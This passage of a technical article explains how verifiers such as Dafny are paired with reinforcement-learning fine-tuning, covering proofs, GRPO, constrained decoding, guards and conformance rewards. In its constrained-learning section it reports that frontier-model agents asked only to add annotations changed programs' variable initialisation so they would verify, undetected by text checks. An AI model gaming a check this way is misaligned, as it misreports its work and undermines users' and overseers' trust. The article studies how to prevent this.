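# Formally verified generation: using a program verifier such as Dafny with reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

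## Program verifiers and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Formally verified generation combines a generative model, such as a large language model, with a program verifier, so that the model's output comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its *specification*. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or other output must satisfy. A *verifier* is a tool that tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification on all inputs, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to run. Much of the work in this area uses Dafny, an open-source programming language in which the programmer writes the specification next to the code and a prover checks the code against it.

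Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifier can be used in two main ways. As a hard constraint, it blocks any output that breaks the specification before it reaches the user. As a reward, it supplies the score, so outputs that break the specification become rarer with training. Blocking guarantees that every output the user receives meets the specification, but it does not make the model better at the task, and the model is useless if the verifier blocks everything it produces.

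An early proposal to combine Dafny with reinforcement learning concerned assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev had shown that reinforcement learning could find assembly programs faster than human-written ones. Brix and Tristan (2024), in *Generation of Verified Assembly Code Using Dafny and Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that such code carries no guarantee of correctness. Exhaustive testing can provide one for sorting a handful of integers, but not for more complex tasks. They described how Dafny can reason about the machine's state as the program executes and prove automatically that the program relates inputs to outputs as required. Using Dafny during training could then guide the search towards programs that are both fast and proved correct. The proposal was an 18-minute workshop talk, and its abstract reports no trained agent,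 but it already frames the problem as making programs as fast as possible while requiring them to be correct.

### A short program and its proof

A function's specification usually has two parts, which together form its *contract*. The *precondition* is what the caller must make true before the call, and the *postcondition* is what the function must make true by the time it returns. The program below adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It adapts an example from Tan's 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, putting the precondition on its own line.

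```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the precondition and the `ensures` line states the postcondition, here the closed formula for the sum. The body computes the same sum with a loop. Loops make proofs harder because they may run any number of times, so a proof cannot step through every iteration. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The two invariants in this program are that `k` stays between 0 and `n` and that `total` equals the sum of the numbers up to `k`. Dafny has to prove three things about them, all easy enough to prove by hand.

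1. They hold on entry. At that point `k` and `total` are both 0. The precondition gives 0 ≤ n, and 0 · 1 / 2 is 0.
2. Each iteration preserves them. Suppose total = k(k + 1)/2 and k < n. The iteration raises k by one and adds the new k to the total, which makes the total k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. That is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. And since k was below n, the new k is at most n.
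3. At exit they imply the postcondition. The loop stops when k < n is false, so k ≥ n. The invariant gives k ≤ n. Hence k = n, and the total is n(n + 1)/2.

This is induction over the number of iterations, so one proof covers every n from 0 upwards. Dafny must also prove that the loop ends, which it does here by finding that n − k decreases with each iteration.

The invariants are *proof annotations*, which help the verifier but don't affect what the program does when it runs. Without the line `invariant 0 <= k <= n`, the program still returns the right sums, but the third step fails because the exit test alone doesn't rule out `k > n`. Writing such annotations is a large part of what a language model has to do in Dafny. Tan observes that the model often needs to produce compact annotations that expose the right intermediate facts, rather than a long proof.

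### From Dafny through Boogie to Z3

Dafny first turns the annotated program into a list of *proof obligations*, which are logical statements that the verifier must prove. For `SumTo`, it must prove that the invariants hold on entry and after each iteration, that the postcondition holds, and that the loop terminates. Other programs produce obligations that the programmer did not write explicitly, such as that an array index stays in bounds or that a caller has met the precondition of the method it calls.

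While Dafny works on one obligation, it may assume that certain other statements are true. Dafny's guide to optimizing verification lists these, including the method's own precondition at the start of its body, the invariants at the start of each iteration, and the postcondition of any method the program has just called. According to Dafny's user's guide, verification is modular, so Dafny considers each method by itself and uses only the specifications of the others. A program that calls `SumTo` can rely on the formula but not on anything about the loop. A proof can therefore include a call to a language model, even though no verifier can prove anything useful about the model's inner workings, provided that something outside the model ensures its output meets a contract.

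The obligations then pass to Boogie, an intermediate verification language, and from there to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, where the formula may involve integers, arrays and similar objects. To prove an obligation, the tools give Z3 the negation, which is true only for values where all the assumptions hold and the obligation fails. If Z3 establishes that no such values exist, the obligation holds whenever the assumptions do. By default, Dafny combines all of a method's obligations into a single query, which it may split if Z3 has trouble solving it.

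After this check, a method is verified, failed or timed out. "Verified" means that Z3 has ruled out a counterexample to every obligation, so the method meets its specification on every input that satisfies the precondition. "Failed" means that at least one obligation remains unproved. Z3 may have returned only "unknown", or it may have returned a counterexample, which Dafny uses to find the failing line and the path that leads to it, according to Dafny's reference manual. "Timed out" means that Z3 reached its limit without an answer.

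A program may be correct even if verification fails or times out. In *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors*, Christakis, Leino and colleagues sort the results of failed verification attempts into genuine errors, spurious warnings and timeouts, and they treat distinguishing genuine errors from spurious ones as the main difficulty in debugging a failed attempt. A programmer can investigate the cause of a failure, but a training loop that turns the result into a number gives a correct program with a missing annotation the same score as an incorrect program.

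Timeouts are a smaller problem. Tan describes the verifier's result as deterministic under a fixed configuration, which is part of its appeal as a reward. But if the time limit is set in seconds, the result can vary between runs, because the time a proof takes depends on the processor's speed at that moment and on what else the machine is running. Dafny can instead limit Z3's resource count, which is the same on every run of the same build on the same platform.

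### Soundness, completeness, and correct programs that fail

A verifier is *sound* if every program it reports as "verified" meets its specification, and *complete* if it reports "verified" for every program that meets its specification. Dafny is not complete. It is designed to be sound, and it is unless there are errors in the solver, the compiler or its own code.

A verifier's soundness guarantee covers only the written specification. If the postcondition of `SumTo` is replaced with `total >= 0`, a body that returns 0 for every n will verify, even though it does not compute the intended sum. Tan uses one symbol for the given specification and another for the intended one. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Re:Form* that proved code may still show behaviour that its specification does not capture.

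Incompleteness has several causes, the most common of which is probably a missing annotation. Dafny's post on the annotation tool dafny-annotator gives a method that finds the integer square root of N by starting from r = 0 and raising r for as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The code and specification are correct, but Dafny cannot verify the method. The upper bound, N < (r + 1)², follows from the loop's exit condition, but Dafny needs a loop invariant to prove the lower bound, r² ≤ N. Adding the line `invariant r*r <= N` allows the method to verify. A user cannot tell from the failure alone whether the cause is a missing annotation, a bug in the code or a mistake in the specification.

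Verification can also fail because no algorithm can decide every statement in non-linear arithmetic, where variables are multiplied together, or in first-order logic with "for all" and "there exists". Z3 therefore relies on heuristics that sometimes miss a proof that exists or search without end. Dafny's optimization guide gives three true lemmas that express much the same fact: setting the last bit of a 32-bit word to zero never makes the number larger. Dafny proves the lemma that treats the word purely as a string of bits. When the word starts out as an integer but the comparison is still between bit strings, the proof uses about seven times the resources. When the comparison is between integers, Dafny (version 4.0.0, with Z3 4.12.1) cannot prove the lemma at all.

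Whether a proof succeeds also depends partly on luck, because Z3 makes many arbitrary choices during its search, some at random and some based on the order and names of things in its input. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) describes how a proof can stop working after an unrelated change, even the renaming of a variable. Dafny has a command that repeats a verification with different random seeds and records how much the effort varies. Its guide recommends keeping the standard deviation of the resource count below 20% of the mean. In the guide's example, one short assertion about converting integers to bits and back reached 47% over ten seeds.

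The effect of incompleteness depends on how the verifier is used. If it filters outputs, a false rejection discards a correct program, which reduces usefulness but not safety. If it supplies the reward, a false rejection trains the model to avoid a correct program. This is not necessarily a problem, since the model may simply learn to write programs that Z3 can verify easily, which is reasonable when the goal is verified programs. However, the reward then measures whether a program is both correct and provable within the limit, which is narrower than correctness.

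### Proof search in Dafny and proof checking in Lean

Dafny is an automatic verifier that takes code with some hints and searches for the proof itself. Lean, the other system that appears often in this literature, is an interactive theorem prover. A person or another program writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Tan's minimal example, the user has to prove that b = a, given that a = b. The user supplies one step, which applies the symmetry of equality. Lean expands that step into a full formal proof, and the kernel checks it. Lean also has commands that search for proofs, but the kernel must check those proofs too.

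Dafny and Lean differ in their *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to be reliable but that nobody has proved correct. Lean's is mainly its kernel, while Dafny's includes the translation to Boogie, Boogie itself and all of Z3. In exchange, Dafny requires much less writing. `SumTo` needed two lines of annotation, whereas the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Coq (a proof assistant similar to Lean), have about eight times as many lines as the compiler.

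The proof burden also seems to affect language models. Tan cites results from the Vericoding benchmark, a collection of 12,504 specifications across several languages, on which models without special training solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. He infers from the gap that the proof burden holds the models back more than unfamiliar syntax does. That is plausible, though the models may also have seen quite different amounts of each language in training.

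### Fine-tuning by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning the *policy* is the thing that acts, and here it is the language model. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Drawing tokens one after another yields a *sample* y, for example a complete Dafny method. A *reward* r(x, y) then scores the finished sample, and training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected reward:

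$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where π_θ is the policy with weights θ. Supervised fine-tuning works otherwise: it trains the model to reproduce a reference answer token by token. With a reward, a program that looks nothing like the reference can earn full marks if it does the job.

The simplest reward from a verifier is 1 if the program verifies and 0 if it does not. Yan and colleagues chose Dafny for their experiments because its verifier checks programs automatically, without human judges. The verifier still needs specifications, which are slow to write by hand. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 220 hours for two computer scientists to write them for 50 entry-level programs, and had a language model draft theirs instead.

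What remains is to turn scores into changes of weights. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from a partial output, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. Verifier rewards make that prediction hard, because the score arrives only when the whole program is there, and half a program says little about whether the finished one will verify. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. As *Part I* (2025) recounts, it comes from the DeepSeekMath work of 2024. For each prompt it draws a group of K samples and scores each against the rest of the group. The *advantage* of sample i is

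$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)+\delta}$$

that is, the sample's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The tiny constant δ prevents a division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for one prompt, the group size Tan used, and two of them verify. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each verified program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. The other common definition of the standard deviation divides by K − 1 and gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the diversity of the group's rewards among the things that affect the estimate. Verified programs get a larger advantage when fewer programs in the group verify. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and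 the model learns nothing from the prompt.

The update then makes the tokens of positive-advantage samples more probable and those of negative-advantage samples less so. To keep any one step small, GRPO takes over a clip from PPO. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

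to the objective. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good sample earns nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth.

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to produce each program, but it doesn't rule any program out. A language model's last computation, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so a program that breaks the specification remains possible after any number of updates, though it may be very rare.

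### The constrained learning problem

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, write the joint problem down in one line. They consider agents, by which they mean programs f that take an input, call language models or other tools along the way, and return an output. With D a set of training examples, R the *task reward*, Φ the precondition and Ψ the postcondition, the problem is

$$\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} R\big(x_i,y_i,f(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \forall x:\ \Phi(x)\Rightarrow\Psi\big(x,f(x)\big)$$

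The goal is to find the agent with the highest average task reward on the training examples, among agents whose output satisfies the postcondition on every valid input. The choice of f includes the weights of the models inside it.

One case from Banerjee and colleagues shows why both the task reward and the constraint are needed. The agent receives a Dafny program without proof annotations and must add them. The reward is 1 if the result verifies within the time limit. The constraint is that the output parses and matches the input program in everything except annotations. Without the constraint, an agent can earn the reward by changing the program into one that is easier to prove. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built on frontier models did this by altering how variables were initialised, and checks that compared text did not detect it. The reward is needed because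 an agent could otherwise satisfy the constraint by returning its input unchanged.

The formula averages over a finite set D, but its "for all" constraint covers every valid input, usually an infinite set. Suppose D tests `SumTo` on each n from 0 to 1,000. A program that adds correctly up to 1,000 and returns 0 for every larger n gets the same score as the correct program. This is true of any scoring rule that uses only outputs on D, however heavily it penalizes mistakes, because neither program makes a mistake on D. A trained model is unlikely to change its behaviour so abruptly at 1,000, but the score does not measure how it behaves away from the training data.

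A penalty for violations has a further weakness, which would remain even if D held every input: training can still favour a violation if it brings enough extra reward. Suppose each violation subtracts one point, and a shortcut adds 0.01 to the average reward while causing a violation once in a thousand outputs. The penalty averages only 0.001, so the shortcut still raises the total. A larger penalty increases the reward a shortcut must add to be worthwhile, but only a hard constraint rules out violations regardless of the reward.

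Each fine-tuning update changes the model's weights, so any earlier result about the model's behaviour, whether from testing or from proof, concerns the model as it was before the update. Banerjee and colleagues therefore require a guarantee that survives every change of weights. Proving properties of a large language model's weights directly is computationally infeasible, so their proof covers only the program around the model and assumes the model may propose anything. The proof therefore holds whatever values training gives the weights.

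## Stating the constraint and choosing where the verifier acts

To set up a task as a constrained learning problem, a designer must decide which requirements go into the hard constraint and which into the task reward. The designer must also choose where in the system to check the constraint, because the same check gives a much stronger guarantee in some places than in others.

### Dividing a task into constraint and reward

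For four tasks, Banerjee and colleagues limit the hard constraint to the minimum that must hold on every input and leave everything else to the reward.

| Task | Hard constraint | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate a Dafny program | The output parses and is the input program plus annotations | The annotated program verifies within the time limit |
| Write an expression that answers a maths word problem | The expression fits a given grammar | The expression is equivalent to the reference answer |
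| Serve a customer by calling software tools | Each call obeys the company's policy, given the calls before it | The conversation resolves the customer's request |
| Recover a formula from noisy data | The formula stays within known bounds | The formula is close to the data |

In the Dafny row, the hard constraint is "it parses and is unchanged" rather than "the program verifies", even though the latter is the property that Dafny proves. A hard constraint has to hold on every valid input, and the valid inputs here are all programs that parse, including programs with bugs that no annotation can repair. No agent could make all of these programs verify, but any agent can meet "it parses and is unchanged" by returning its input. A user who runs Dafny can also easily notice a failed proof, but may miss a change to the program.

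Zero violations on this task therefore means that the agent never altered a program. Banerjee and colleagues' agent still left some programs without a proof, getting 97.0% of the test programs verified on the HumanEvalDafny benchmark and 89.1% on DafnyBench. A team that wants to release only verified programs can still make verification the constraint if it permits "no program found" as an output.

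In the customer-service task, a checker enforces the constraint on each tool call before it runs. It compares the call with those already made, so it can require, for example, that the agent confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. The reward covers the whole conversation, because it isn't clear until the end whether the customer got what they came for. Without the constraint, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, broke the policy in 76.3% of the retail conversations and 68.4% of the airline ones.

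In the formula task, as with `SumTo`, testing finitely many values cannot settle the constraint. In one example the data are noisy values of √(1.23·x), and the designer knows in advance that for x ≥ 0 the formula f must satisfy

$$f(x)\ge x^{0.8}\ \text{ if } x\le 1,\qquad f(x)\ge \sqrt{x}\ \text{ if } x\ge 1.$$

A formula can fit every data point closely and still fall below these bounds elsewhere. PySR, a widely used program that searches for well-fitting formulas, broke the known bounds on test data in 22 of the 35 problems (62.86%).

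### Penalties and rewards during training

Using the check to score outputs in training makes violations rarer, but it guarantees nothing about any single output. Constrained reinforcement learning is a refinement of the penalty. Instead of fixing the price of a violation in advance, it sets a limit d on the expected cost of violations:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

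Here J_r is the policy's expected reward and J_C is its expected total cost. A common method subtracts λ(J_C − d) from the reward and raises the multiplier λ while J_C exceeds the limit d.

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained a controller for a simulated colonoscope this way. Each time step in contact with the bowel wall added one point, and the limit was 500 points. A limit of zero would be preferable, but they note that numerical optimization rarely reaches it. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a policy can meet it even if some runs go far above 500. Further training can also raise the average again.

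### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This applies to every prompt and still holds after any weight update, because the program computes the permitted tokens without using the weights. It guarantees that the text so far can always be completed into a valid output. If the model reaches its length limit before completing the output, the result is an invalid fragment.

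Constrained decoding needs a quick way to tell whether a partial text can still be completed validly. Grammars provide one, and so do a few simple rules about meaning, such as "use only the variables named in the problem". Dafny doesn't, because it checks whole programs. Constrained decoding also needs the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used with models whose providers don't expose them.

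It can also distort what the model writes. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A nine times in ten and with token B otherwise. After A, only 1% of its continuations fit the grammar, and after B all of them do. If the model writes freely and somebody keeps only the valid answers, about 92% of them begin with B, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92. Under constrained decoding both tokens are permitted at the start, since each can lead to something valid. So 90% of the answers begin with A, and the decoder then forces each of them into a continuation to which the model gave a probability of 1%. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, cite a 2024 demonstration of this distortion by Park and others, and add that the methods that correct it need many samples for each prompt. (Banerjee and Suresh later worked on *SEVerA* too.)

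A strict grammar can also leave a model too few steps to work out an answer. *CRANE* proves a version of this for grammars with finitely many valid outputs, and it is an open question whether the proof extends to others. For example, suppose a model must decide whether one junction on a map of one-way streets can be reached from another, and the grammar permits only 0 or 1 as the answer. The model then has to compute the answer in a single step. In one step, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Reachability is not in TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NL, and most theorists believe that the two differ. A suitable transformer can solve the problem if it may write out intermediate steps first.

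CRANE constrains only the answer. The model is prompted to put its expressions between the markers `<<` and `>>`. It writes freely until `<<` appears, and the constraint then applies until `>>`. After that the model writes freely again, because it may write several expressions before the final one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with variables in place of numbers, using nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All nine gave more correct answers with CRANE than with free reasoning or a constraint from the first token, by 2 to 10 percentage points over the better alternative. Between 88% and 100% of the expressions written with CRANE parsed, but for seven of the nine models this share was lower than with a constraint from the first token. CRANE doesn't constrain an expression if the model never writes `<<`, and the token limit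 can cut an expression short.

They also tested three models on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems to translate into logical formulas. The FOLIO grammar already allowed reasoning in comments, and the full constraint beat free reasoning for every model. This fits the explanation that a constraint does harm mainly when it leaves no room to reason, although CRANE still scored 3 to 7 points higher than the full constraint.

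### Filtering without a fallback

A filter checks finished outputs and returns only those that pass, without changing how the model generates them. It can enforce any property that a program can check, including whether Dafny verifies the output, and it works with closed models. Redrawing samples independently also avoids the distortion described above, so 92% of the answers that pass would begin with B. Everything the filter returns meets the specification, regardless of the prompt and the weights, but sometimes it returns nothing.

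Banerjee and colleagues reject filters because, when a filter finds no acceptable output, a larger program that calls the model has no value to continue with. They mention, as future work, letting the call raise an error that the surrounding program handles. For a person who has asked for a program, however, "none found" may be a good answer.

*Proof2Silicon* (Jha, Wan and Chen, 2025) combines such a filter with reinforcement learning but freezes the large model that writes the code. That model writes a Dafny program from a prompt. If Dafny finds errors, a small language model uses the program and the errors to edit the prompt, and the large model tries again, for up to seven attempts. Training changes only the small model. It uses PPO, with a bonus if the next program verifies and otherwise a penalty that grows with the number of errors. Training took about 100 hours on two H100 processors.

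The next table gives the share of 100 DafnyBench tasks that ended in a verified program. All three columns include error feedback between attempts.

| Frozen model | No small model | Untrained small model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-o1-mini | 35% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 21% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemini-2-Flash | 33% | 32% | 55% |

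Training the small model helped in all five cases, though with only 100 tasks, a difference such as 44% versus 50% could be chance. The trained model seems useful mainly for responding to errors. With a single attempt and no feedback, it raised Gemini-2-Flash from 20% to 29% and changed the other four by at most two points. Even the best combination produced no program for 45 of the 100 tasks. All five large models are now old, and current ones would presumably leave fewer tasks unsolved.

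Jha and colleagues then translate the verified programs into circuit designs and report a success rate of up to 72%. That figure comes from a run without feedback, in which 21 of the 29 verified programs became circuit designs. That run therefore produced designs for 21 of the original 100 tasks, while the best run produced designs for 38.

The proof also covers only the Dafny program. The translation removes Dafny's library and converts numbers to fixed-size types such as 32-bit integers, and the team did not simulate the resulting circuits to check that they behave like the programs. Dafny's integers have no upper limit. If this translation turned `total` in `SumTo` from the previous section into a 32-bit signed integer, the result for n = 65,536 would not fit, even though Dafny's proof covers every n. So a designer who wants a guarantee about the delivered product has to check that product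 or trust every translation step after the check.

### Guards and proofs about the surrounding program

A guard is a filter with a fallback, a fixed program that supplies the output when the check rejects every sample. Dafny has proved that the fallback meets the contract, so every call to the guard returns an output that meets it if the input satisfies the precondition, whatever the model's weights. However, someone has to find such a fallback, and its outputs usually earn little reward. In the annotation task, the fallback returns the input program unchanged.

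Robotics uses a close relative of the guard called a shield, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before the robot carries it out. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much running a shield at every step slows the system. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, runs took 31 to 40 times as long, although the shield overrode only about 5% to 11% of the actions. The slowdown is so large partly because the network is small and fast. A language model is already slow, so the relative slowdown is much smaller. On HumanEvalDafny, Banerjee and colleagues' agent took 18.2 seconds per program, including repeated model calls and Dafny's checks, compared with 9.8 seconds for a plain call to the model.

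A guard checks one output at a time, which is not enough for the formula task, where the constraint concerns every x. Banerjee and colleagues close this gap with their proof about the program around the model, which relies only on the contracts of the guarded calls. In their example the program computes a·x^d, where small neural networks choose a and d. One guard keeps a between 1 and 1.5, and the other keeps d between 0.5 and 0.8. The proof is short:

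1. If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, a smaller exponent never makes the power smaller. Since d ≤ 0.8, x^d ≥ x^0.8.
2. If x ≥ 1, a larger exponent never makes the power smaller. Since d ≥ 0.5, x^d ≥ √x.
3. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, cannot push either result below its bound.

The bounds therefore hold for every pair of values that the networks could return, even before training. Training then produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of √1.23 ≈ 1.109 and 0.5. Dafny rejected an earlier candidate, a·x + b with a and b both between 0 and 1. If the networks returned 0 for both, that formula would be 0 everywhere and break the bounds.

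The proof depends on facts about how powers behave, which Banerjee and colleagues gave Dafny as axioms. Dafny does not prove these axioms, so they are part of the trusted base. The search for a provable program can also fail, as it did for 2 of their 35 formula problems.

### Verifying the network itself

The remaining option is to prove that the trained network itself satisfies the property, then run it without a guard. As Z3 does for Dafny, a solver searches for a counterexample, which here is an input that satisfies the precondition but makes the network's output violate the postcondition. Each weight update requires a new proof.

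The colonoscopy study by Corsi and colleagues is an early example of combining formal verification with constrained training. To keep the network small enough to verify, they reduced the camera image to a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values. The network took these 16 values as inputs and had 5 possible actions. A bright area means that the bowel wall is close, so they wrote four properties, one for each edge of the image. Each property forbids the controller from steering towards that edge when it is bright and the rest of the image is dark.

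They trained 5,000 policies and ran the verifier on 300 of the best from each training method. All 300 policies trained with plain PPO broke the property for the upper edge, so none met all four properties. Of the 300 trained with the cost limit, 221 broke that property and three met all four. The navigation results did not reveal these violations, since both methods reached the end of every simulated colon each time. In one case, the unsafe input differed from a safe one by 0.18 in a single brightness value.

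Three in 300 is a poor yield, but the training constraint differed from the verified properties. The cost function counted contact with the wall and did not include brightness. The result shows that constrained training can make compliant policies more common, but someone still has to verify each policy to find the compliant ones.

Good test results did not predict compliance in the 2024 shielding study either. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on the two-dimensional navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. The researchers then used the verifier to map the input regions where a policy is provably safe, and ran the shield only outside them. That cut the shield's overhead by 41% to 65% in this task. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, and an update to the weights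 would make the map out of date.

All these networks are tiny compared with language models. Verifying a network exactly is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. In 2024 Corsi and colleagues remarked that it was unclear how to verify a large language model at all, and in 2026 Banerjee and colleagues still treated the problem as intractable. Language models are also harder to verify because they compute each token in a separate pass that depends on the tokens before it. A property of a finished program therefore involves hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

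### Choosing a placement

For a language model, the choice of where the verifier acts usually depends on whether "no output" is acceptable and whether a simple safe output always exists. A system can also combine placements. *SEVerA*, for instance, puts guards around the model calls, verifies the program that contains them, and then uses rewards in training so that the guards reject fewer outputs.

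| Placement | What it guarantees | For which inputs | After a weight update | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or reward in training | Nothing about a single output | None | Violations may become more or less common | Occasional violations are tolerable, or another check follows |
| Constrained decoding | The text so far can always become a valid output | All prompts | Still holds | The constraint is a grammar and the model exposes its token probabilities |
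| Filter without a fallback | Every returned output passes the check | All inputs, but some get no output | Still holds, though the share of inputs with an output may change | "None found" is an acceptable answer |
| Guard with a fallback | Every call returns an output that meets its contract | All that satisfy the precondition | Still holds | The system must always return something, and a simple safe output exists |
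| Proof about the program around guarded calls | The whole program meets its specification | All that satisfy the precondition | Still holds | Several calls interact, or no check on a single output can settle the constraint |
| Verification of the network | The network meets the property without a guard | All in the region verified | Lost until somebody repeats the proof | The network is small and fixed, and a check at every step would be too slow |

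## Fine-tuning a guarded model

Once a model has a guard, every output that reaches the user meets the contract, whatever the model's weights are. Training cannot change that, but it can make the system more useful. The guard that Banerjee and colleagues use draws up to five samples, returns the first that passes, and runs the fallback if none do. If a model's samples always fail, the user always gets the fallback's output, which training doesn't change.

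### Violations that the task reward misses

The simplest way to train a guarded agent is to score its final output with the task reward. In the maths word problems, the fallback returns the expression `0`, which fits the grammar. If the model's first four samples are malformed and the fifth is correct, the agent receives the full reward, just as it would if the first sample were correct. If all five are malformed, the agent returns `0` and receives no reward, whether the samples were one bracket short of valid or complete nonsense.

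The formula task has a numerical version of this problem. Its guard replaces any value of the coefficient a outside the range 1 to 1.5 with the nearer endpoint, so the program uses 1.5 whether the network proposes 2 or 30. Both proposals get the same reward, and training on that reward does not push the network towards the true value of about 1.11.

Robotics researchers face a similar difficulty with shields, which they often call safety filters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the current policy's own actions, must store the action the controller proposed, not the corrected one. The algorithm then credits the proposed action with the results of the corrected action.

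### The conformance reward

Banerjee and colleagues add a second reward, which scores the model's samples before the guard acts. *Conformance* is the share of those samples that meet the contract. For a prompt p and weights θ it is

$$C_\theta(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\,y_j\text{ meets the contract}\,]$$

where y₁ to y_K are the model's samples for that prompt, K is 5, and the bracket counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The conformance reward is the average of C over all the prompts that the agent sends to the model while it runs on the training set D. For an agent f with k guarded calls, the combined objective is

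$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\big(R(x,y,f(x))+\eta\big)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\big(\lambda\,C_i(\theta_i)+\eta\big)$$

In the first sum, R is the task reward for the agent's final output f(x). In the second, θ_i stands for the model's weights at call i, and C_i(θ_i) is the conformance reward at that call. The user chooses the positive constant λ. The tiny constant η keeps the logarithm finite when a reward is zero.

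The table below compares a model whose samples pass 80% of the time with one whose samples pass 20% of the time. The calculations use λ = 1, leave out η and assume that the guard's draws are independent.

| | Four of five pass | One of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Its logarithm | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Chance that the guard needs the fallback | 0.03% | 33% |
| Average number of samples drawn | 1.25 | 3.36 |

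On a prompt where the guard finds a correct sample from either model, both models get the same task reward, but their conformance terms still differ by log 4, about 1.39. The logarithm also makes improvement count for more on the worst prompts. Going from one pass in five to two in five adds 0.69, while going from four in five to five in five adds 0.22.

The constant λ affects the comparison between models only when conformance is so close to zero that η is no longer negligible. Otherwise, a larger λ adds the same amount to both models' scores, because the difference between log(0.8λ) and log(0.2λ) is log 4 for every λ. To make conformance count for more, a designer would have to multiply the logarithm itself. Banerjee and colleagues list their other training settings but give no values for λ or η.

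### Splitting the objective between calls

Tuning all the calls together is practical for small networks but takes a lot of compute for an agent that calls a language model several times. Banerjee and colleagues therefore train each call separately. The conformance term can be split exactly this way because, once a run has fixed the prompts, conformance at each call depends only on that call's weights.

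The task reward depends on all the calls together, so here they approximate. A sample gets task reward only if it is identical to the agent's final output. The score of sample y_j becomes

$$r_j=\log\big(R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y_j=f(x)]+\eta\big)+\log\big(\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[y_j\text{ meets the contract}]+\eta\big)$$

A call whose output only feeds a later step therefore earns reward only for conformance. If one call drafted a plan and another carried it out, the first would earn reward for a valid plan, but no extra reward for a good one. A correct expression also earns no task reward if it is written differently from the equivalent one the agent returned.

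GRPO turns these scores into advantages by comparing samples for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight expressions, of which three are malformed, four are valid but wrong, and one is correct and becomes the agent's output. With λ = 1, the three kinds of sample have evenly spaced scores, so the advantages don't depend on η.

| Sample | Advantage from task reward alone | Advantage from both rewards |
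|---|---|---|
| Malformed | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| Valid but wrong | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Correct | +2.65 | +1.89 |

The conformance term makes the model avoid malformed expressions more strongly, but it also makes the four wrong answers more likely. The term helps most when no sample is correct. With three malformed samples and five valid but wrong ones, the task reward gives every sample an advantage of zero, while the combined reward still trains the model to write valid expressions. If all eight samples are malformed, the model learns nothing from either reward.

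To keep training cheap, Banerjee and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each weight matrix W that it adapts and trains a small addition to it, so the model computes with

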